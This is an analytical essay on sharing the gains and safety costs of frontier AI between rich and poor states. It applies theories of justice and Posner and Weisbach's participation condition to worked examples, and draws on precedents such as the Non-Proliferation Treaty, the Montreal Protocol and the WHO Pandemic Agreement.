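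By late 2026 the fund was still only a proposal. In February Guterres set a target of $3bn, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations (The Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). In November he said only that he had proposed a fund, though a related network for training and cooperation had grown to 27 centres (WAM, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*), so his successor will probably have to persuade donors.

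The United States seems unlikely to donate to a fund for training and computing. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that the country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The fund would need money from countries that distrust the organisation running it, even though it would not control anyone's AI. South Korea plans a global AI hub with international organisations and development banks, which might attract some of the same donors.

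### Would markets do the job?

These schemes may be unnecessary if AI soon becomes cheap everywhere, a possibility Dennis and colleagues take seriously. By early 2025 the price of using leading models was falling quickly, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times.

In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model through a programming interface cost about $18 a month. That was 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. If the price of the same performance fell by 90%, the bill would be $1.80, or 0.9% in India and 1.7% in Ethiopia. The newest models might still cost more, but some users, such as clinics, may not need them.

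Falling prices had not produced equal use by April 2025. World Bank figures show that ChatGPT was then far more common among internet users in rich countries than in poor ones. Because these figures cover only people who are online, a lack of connections cannot explain the whole gap. Language, skills, slow devices and a shortage of useful local services may all contribute. The gap is wider across the whole population. In sub-Saharan Africa, one study found that 47% of city residents but only 12% of rural residents had internet access. Another found that women there were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet.

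Equal access would not guarantee equal benefits either. Dennis and colleagues point out that people with the skills and resources to use AI well may gain most from it. A luck egalitarian would therefore ask whether C's poorest people also get the training and devices they need.

Even if markets spread AI, they may do so slowly. Suppose a diagnostic system is worth $10bn a year to C, and A could introduce it there now at a cost of $4bn. If the market would take three years to bring it to C, introducing it now gains C $30bn. If the market would take three months, C gains only $2.5bn, and A would do better to spend the money on something else. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in November 2026 that AI needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries, according to dpa-AFX. Microsoft has an interest in saying so because it sells AI, but the remark also suggests that a leading seller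 thinks the market is moving too slowly.

Markets could also spread the use of AI without spreading the income from it. That might satisfy someone who thinks C is owed access, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks C is owed part of A's $800bn or control over the systems C's hospitals rely on.

### When sharing deepens dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that "sharing" may reproduce the dependence it is meant to relieve. They also object that talk of AI's "benefits" hides how much of the profit comes from extraction elsewhere. Earlier agreements give reason for doubt. Poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research and usually received little of what came from it, such as products for fighting pandemics. The United Nations called for the exploration of space to benefit all humankind, but poorer nations still lag far behind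 in using space technology. Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the United States and China to use AI, like foreign aid, to win allies.

Dennis and colleagues describe how this could turn into coercion. A might restrict sales of chips that C's companies would otherwise have bought, then offer to relax the restriction if C supported A's policies. C would be no better off than before the restriction, but A could call the offer generous. Or A could supply C's public services for years and then, once C had no alternative, threaten to stop. A contract that made C use only A's cloud services would have a similar effect.

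Refusing help would not make C independent, however, because its clinics would probably buy A's models anyway, under commercial contracts that may protect them even less than a treaty would. The danger also varies with the form of help. An openly released model on C's own computers keeps working if A withdraws its support. Cash leaves C free to choose a supplier, but A can still pressure a government that relies on yearly payments by threatening to stop them.

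Wiaterek and Snoeij want poorer countries to shape the terms of benefit-sharing. They suggest that India could lead because technology companies need its market. India was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. C, with an economy of $200bn, has much less to bargain with and would have to join other countries to get similar terms. A country that succeeds alone may also win a better deal only for itself.

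### What each view would say

Most of these schemes are compatible with more than one view of justice, but for different reasons and up to different amounts. The table assumes that C is still as poor as in the example. Nozick would reject any scheme that governments pay for through redistributive taxes.

| Scheme | Who would require it | Who would permit it | Who would find it too little |
|---|---|---|---|
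| Markets alone | Nozick | Nagel, once severe need is met; Rawls, once C is well-ordered and trade is fair | The capabilities approach; republicans, if C depends on one supplier; a worldwide difference principle |
| Computing, training and data | Republicans, if C cannot otherwise refuse a supplier's terms; Rawls, if C's institutions need them | Nagel | A worldwide difference principle |
| Cheap access to finished systems | Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, unless C benefits in another way | Nagel and Rawls | Republicans, if A can withdraw it at will; a worldwide difference principle |
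| An institute that can license innovations | Risse could support it for essential medicines | Rawls, if peoples agree to it by treaty | A worldwide difference principle |
| Aid of 0.7% of income ($91bn) | The capabilities approach, for $90bn; Rawls, for $30bn a year over ten years; Nagel, for $5bn | Nagel and Rawls, above those amounts | A worldwide difference principle |
| The windfall clause ($3.5bn to $55bn) | None of them, as a voluntary promise | Nozick, Nagel and Rawls | The capabilities approach; a worldwide difference principle |
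| A global dividend | Common ownership of knowledge, if freedom to use ideas is not enough; a worldwide difference principle, at the level best for the poorest | Nagel and Rawls | A worldwide difference principle, if the dividend is small |
| The UN fund ($1bn to $3bn) | Rawls, as a small part of assistance | Nagel; Nozick, if private donors pay | Rawls, if C gets nothing else; the capabilities approach; a worldwide difference principle |

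## Treaties that must leave every state better off

Almost every scheme for sharing AI's gains needs the consent of a government that would lose money under it, and no court can make that government sign a treaty. Eric Posner and David Weisbach, law professors at the University of Chicago, think negotiators should therefore keep fairness out of treaty-making and look for terms that benefit every state.

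In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), Eric Posner and David Weisbach argue that a climate treaty must satisfy a principle they call International Paretianism, under which "all states must believe themselves to be better off by their lights." The name refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who studied changes that help some people and harm nobody. Weisbach later called the name a mistake, because a treaty that a government wants may still harm some of its people. A slightly weaker version, the participation condition, requires a treaty to leave each state no worse off, by its own reckoning, than it would be with no treaty.

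Posner and Weisbach (2013), in *International Paretianism*, say the principle rules out nearly all the major proposals for a climate treaty. They want negotiators to stop using climate treaties to right past wrongs or redistribute wealth. According to the University of Chicago's summary of their book, they strongly favour efforts to improve economic justice, but think that adding these efforts to a climate treaty would doom it and leave poor countries far worse off.

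### What A, B and C would sign

Suppose the $60bn safety programme takes half a percentage point off the yearly chance that all three countries lose everything. If each country counts only the ordinary income it might lose that year, the programme is worth 0.5% of that income, which is $40bn for A, $20bn for B and $1bn for C, or $61bn in total. The table shows each country's benefit minus its payment under the main cost-sharing rules, in billions of dollars.

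| Rule | A's net gain | B's net gain | C's net gain | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor-pays | −14 | +14 | +1 | A |
| Beneficiary-pays | −8 | +9.2 | −0.2 | A and C |
| Ability-to-pay | −2 | +2 | +1 | A |
| Equal shares per head | +20 | 0 | −19 | C |

Each rule leads at least one country to refuse, although the programme is worth more than it costs. All three will sign only if A pays no more than $40bn, B no more than $20bn and C no more than $1bn. C can still pay nothing, but only if A and B pay exactly their limits and gain nothing overall.

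B therefore has to pay at least $19bn, compared with $6bn under contributor-pays, even though A has 90% of the frontier computing. This is because the condition measures each state's gains against a world without a treaty, where A goes on endangering B and pays nothing for it. Anyone who thinks A has a duty not to endanger foreigners will see the extra $13bn as a payment to A for doing what it should do anyway.

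A's refusal also depends on which losses its officials count. A disaster would destroy AI gains as well as ordinary income. Counting the AI gains raises the programme's value to $44bn for A and $20.9bn for B, and all three countries would then accept ability-to-pay. If A's officials also counted ten years of lost income instead of one, A would gain from paying the whole $60bn itself.

Meeting the condition may still not be enough, because a state may do better by staying out while others go ahead. In the original example, A and B could just about run the programme without C, and C would get $1bn of protection for nothing. To secure C's money or cooperation, a treaty must offer its members something that outsiders don't get.

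### Counting lives

If losing everything means everyone dies, the programme saves an expected 500,000 lives a year in each country. Under contributor-pays, A would spend $108,000 for each of its own people saved. American government agencies often value a life at $10m or more when assessing safety rules. At $10m a life, the programme is worth $5,000bn a year to A, so A should accept any of the rules in the table.

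C has cheaper ways to save lives. At $5,000 a life, vaccines and clinics could save 500,000 people there for $2.5bn, so C should pay no more than that for the programme. It would now accept the $1.2bn it would owe under beneficiary-pays. It would still refuse an equal share, because the $20bn, if spent on clinics, would save four million people.

Once lives count, A could pay nearly all of the $60bn or almost none of it and still be no worse off than without a treaty. The condition now rules out few ways to split the cost, so the countries must choose among them by some idea of fairness or by bargaining power. Fairness and self-interest conflict most sharply when a treaty is worth barely more than it costs, which is an odd assumption to make about preventing a catastrophe.

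### What critics say about International Paretianism

The philosopher Dale Jamieson points out in *Climate Change, Consequentialism, and the Road Ahead* (2013) that what makes a state better off "by its own lights" could include almost anything, from a large army to a vast number of religious scholars. A state might even count other countries' welfare as part of its own. On this reading, the principle means little more than that states sign treaties whose results they want. If it means instead that states never act against their economic interests, it is false, since they sometimes fight costly wars for democracy or human rights in remote places.

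Posner and Weisbach reply that they mean the principle as a limit on what is politically feasible, and that extremely redistributive treaties fall outside it. Jamieson agrees that there are limits but thinks the principle does little to locate them. Locating them requires finding out what each country cares about. Green ideas have wide support in much of Europe, for instance, while many Americans distrust treaties in general. A's refusal in the example also depends on what it cares about, since we assumed that it counts only one year's income.

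Jamieson agrees that a climate treaty should not be a vehicle for general redistribution of wealth. A safety treaty that tried to close the 40-to-1 gap between A and C would very likely fail. But asking A to pay $42bn instead of $40bn because its companies create most of the danger is a much smaller demand. *Climate Justice*, a review of the book in the Michigan Law Review, makes a similar distinction. It accepts that overly aggressive ethical claims could derail an agreement, but argues that developed countries have a special responsibility for climate change and should accept stricter limits on their emissions.

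Caney takes feasibility seriously too, but he thinks that if a government rejects a fair treaty because voters would punish it for complying, the voters have a duty not to punish it. Posner, in *Response to Simon Caney on feasibility and climate change justice*, answers that voters recognise no such duty, "so we are back where we started". This is a good answer for advising A's negotiators, who have to work with the voters they have, but it does not excuse the voters. If the programme fails because they won't pay another $2bn, the treaty was infeasible only because of their choice.

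Poor countries can refuse too. At the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, a few large countries negotiated an accord behind closed doors, and the chief negotiator for the developing countries compared it to the Holocaust. The conference "took note" of the text instead of adopting it. If C's government would rather have no treaty than a humiliating one, a humiliating treaty leaves C worse off by its own reckoning, so fairness becomes part of the participation condition. Demands for fairness can also make agreement impossible, for example if A will pay at most $40bn and C will not join unless A pays more.

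Even a treaty that benefits every state leaves open who gets the surplus. Posner and Weisbach suggest that the most efficient way to use a climate treaty's surplus would be to reward states that cut emissions early. For AI, this might mean rewarding states that tested their models carefully before anyone required it, in which case a state with no models to test would get none of the surplus.

### Benefits in exchange for restraint

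A state that a treaty would leave worse off may still sign if the others offer it something. In return, it would usually have to accept some form of restraint, such as stopping chip smugglers or refusing to host certain data centres. Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits conditional on safety commitments. They compare this to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that promoted civilian nuclear technology.

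Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a version based on chips. An international agency would set safety rules and monitor compliance, and members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied. A country could not avoid the rules by stockpiling chips, because chips go out of date within a few years. The controls would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so ordinary computers would be unaffected.

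Belfield notes that once such a regime existed, even states that disliked it would have a reason to join. Suppose C would lose $3bn a year without the chips and $1bn a year by following the rules. It would join, but would be $1bn a year worse off than if nobody had made the agreement. A state's signature therefore doesn't prove that a treaty meets the participation condition.

Suppose a company wants to build a frontier data centre in C, which would earn C $2bn a year. The centre would be as safe as those in A, but adding another developer would raise the yearly chance of losing everything by 0.03 percentage points. Measured by ordinary income, the added risk costs A $2.4bn, B $1.2bn and C $0.06bn. C's net gain would be $1.94bn, so it would give up the project for any payment above that. A and B would together lose $3.6bn, so they would gain by paying C anything less.

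If A and B pay C $1.95bn, C gains $10m and A and B gain $1.65bn between them. If they pay $2.77bn, each side gains $0.83bn. Both deals leave everyone better off, but in the first, A and B use their stronger position to keep nearly all of the gain. Payment in kind might help both sides. If A could provide AI services that cost it $1bn but were worth $3bn to C, C would gain more than from either cash payment, and A and B would spend less.

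A can also exploit C by selling it something it is already owed. On Nagel's view, A must help relieve severe need in C, at a cost of $5bn a year. If A stopped paying for food and medicine and then offered to resume in return for C's vote or its data, C might well accept, and it would be better off than without the aid. But it would have given up its vote or data for help that A already owed it. States should not sell warnings about dangerous models either. Dennis and colleagues mention that the United States gives other governments, including China, data to prevent satellite collisions, because a collision harms everyone who uses space.

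B is a different kind of partner because it could build frontier AI itself. A state that expects a share of the gains has less to lose by coming second, so sharing could persuade B not to race. But Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology encourages racing, because it brings the lagging state close enough to think it can win. It would therefore be safer for A to offer money or finished services than training methods. B would want some of the payment early, because if A's lead became overwhelming, A could stop paying and B could do nothing about it.

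### Paying a state that makes threats

Suppose B announces a training run without the usual safeguards. The run would earn B $5bn but add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of losing everything. That added risk would cost A $8bn, B $4bn and C $0.2bn, so B would still gain $1bn overall. If A pays B $4bn to cancel, A is $4bn better off than if the run had gone ahead, B is $3bn better off and C is safer. The deal meets the participation condition, but it rewards B for recklessness and gives it a reason to announce another run next year.

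C's data centre and B's training run both add risk, but C was giving up something that A does itself, so the payment to C was compensation. B would be giving up something that no state may do to its neighbours. Paying B may still be wise, just as a family may pay a ransom it doesn't owe. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two nuclear power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. The deal collapsed after about eight years with the reactors unfinished, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The deal had delayed the programme, but it also showed other governments that a weapons programme can be worth money.

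### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognized five states as nuclear powers and required the other parties to renounce nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. In return, it promised them help with nuclear energy, access to any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, and good-faith negotiations on disarmament.

The states without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their promise not to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, and nine have them now. The treaty is not the only reason, since American allies also relied on American protection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

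Disarmament has gone less well. The number of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But the last treaty limiting those two arsenals expired in February 2026, and some states are building more weapons. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May was the third in a row to fail. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran.

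The result fits the participation condition fairly well, because most countries are safer if their neighbours also forgo nuclear weapons. It does not fit the idea of a fair return, because the nuclear powers received restraint that inspectors could check, while they promised to disarm but set no deadline. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse. C could avoid this mistake by promising restraint for five years at a time and renewing only if A had paid.

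Belfield expects critics to say that an agreement on chips would, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, unfairly divide states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. State A could reduce the unfairness by admitting inspectors to its own data centres, which the treaty did not require the nuclear powers to do with their facilities.

### The Law of the Sea

Parts of the deep seabed are covered with lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt and other metals. In 1982 the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind". An international authority would license mining and share the proceeds, and its own company, the Enterprise, would mine on humanity's behalf. The convention required each private applicant to propose two sites of equal value, and the authority would reserve one for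 the Enterprise or a developing country. It also required miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms, and member states to help finance the Enterprise's first mine. Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

President Reagan refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and most other industrialised states did not ratify it. An agreement in 1994 dropped the compulsory technology sales, the production limits and the duty to finance the first mine. It also guaranteed the United States a seat on the International Seabed Authority's council if it joined. Most rich states then joined. The agreement kept the reserved mining sites and the words "common heritage".

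The 1982 text came close to the principle of common ownership that philosophers such as Steiner defend, and it added some help based on need. The 1994 revision fits the participation condition much better. The history seems to support Posner and Weisbach, since the fairer treaty failed to attract the states with the money and technology to mine. Yet the United States still has not ratified the convention, although presidents of both parties have supported it. Ratification needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so a minority of senators can block a treaty that the president thinks is in the national interest. It is therefore unclear whose judgment should decide whether a treaty leaves a state better off.

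By 2025, poor countries had received no share of seabed mining profits because nobody had begun commercial mining under the International Seabed Authority's rules. That April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under American law for mining in international waters, outside the authority's system. C should therefore be careful about giving up anything today for a share of profits that may arrive decades later or never.

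### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries had used most of these chemicals. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out because they did not want to pay more for refrigerators to solve a problem that others had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

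If a refrigerator factory in C had to spend $10m on new equipment that would later save it $2m, the fund would pay about $8m, so C would neither lose nor profit by complying. The fund therefore applies the participation condition to recipients almost exactly. Donors contribute according to the United Nations budget scale, which is based mainly on ability to pay. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and major decisions need a majority of each group.

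Of the four treaties, the protocol came closest to fulfilling its commitments. Its fund has paid out more than $4bn, every UN member has joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the listed ozone-depleting chemicals.

It also had unusual advantages. An American government study in 1987 estimated the protocol's long-run benefits to the United States at over $3,500bn, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, and the costs at about $21bn. The United States would have gained even by acting alone. Manufacturers could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, and members could not trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. If safety rules for AI saved as many lives for as little money, A could easily pay all of C's costs. But B has no substitute for a frontier model it agrees not to train, so its "incremental costs" would be much larger and harder to calculate.

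### The Pandemic Agreement

During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries bought enough vaccine for their populations several times over while poorer ones waited. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 to prevent a repeat. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous new pathogens, and manufacturers would share the resulting products.

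The agreement sets a target for each participating manufacturer to make 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO as it produces them during a pandemic ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). The manufacturer would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices, and WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need. A fixed share was one of developing countries' key demands, according to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025). But 20% would be well short of an equal share per head, because low- and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half the world's people.

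Technology transfer was the last point in dispute. Some states wanted firm obligations, and others wanted transfer to be voluntary. The final text mostly refers to transfer "as mutually agreed".

The 20% share fits the idea of a fair return, because it rewards countries for data that make the vaccines possible. The distribution rule follows need. So far the agreement has delivered nothing, because the members have not finished the annex that will set out the details. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* reports that states cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex. In November 2026 the members said they still aimed to finish it in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

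According to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), rich countries want a database of pathogen data that scientists everywhere can easily use. Open sharing helped others to develop COVID-19 vaccines quickly after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Some poorer countries, however, want to admit only users who register and sign contracts with WHO, because once their data are public they have nothing left to bargain with.

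COVID-19 killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to the Hindustan Times. Almost any reasonable annex would therefore leave every country better off than no annex, but the members still cannot agree on one. When the joint gain is large, many treaties are possible, but states also have more to argue over.

A similar bargain for AI might be easier in one respect. If C's clinics report a dangerous fault in A's model and A's engineers repair it, A can share the repair with C and still have full use of it, whereas in a vaccine shortage A cannot use a dose that goes to C. Access to the model is more like the vaccine, because running it takes chips that A's own customers may want.
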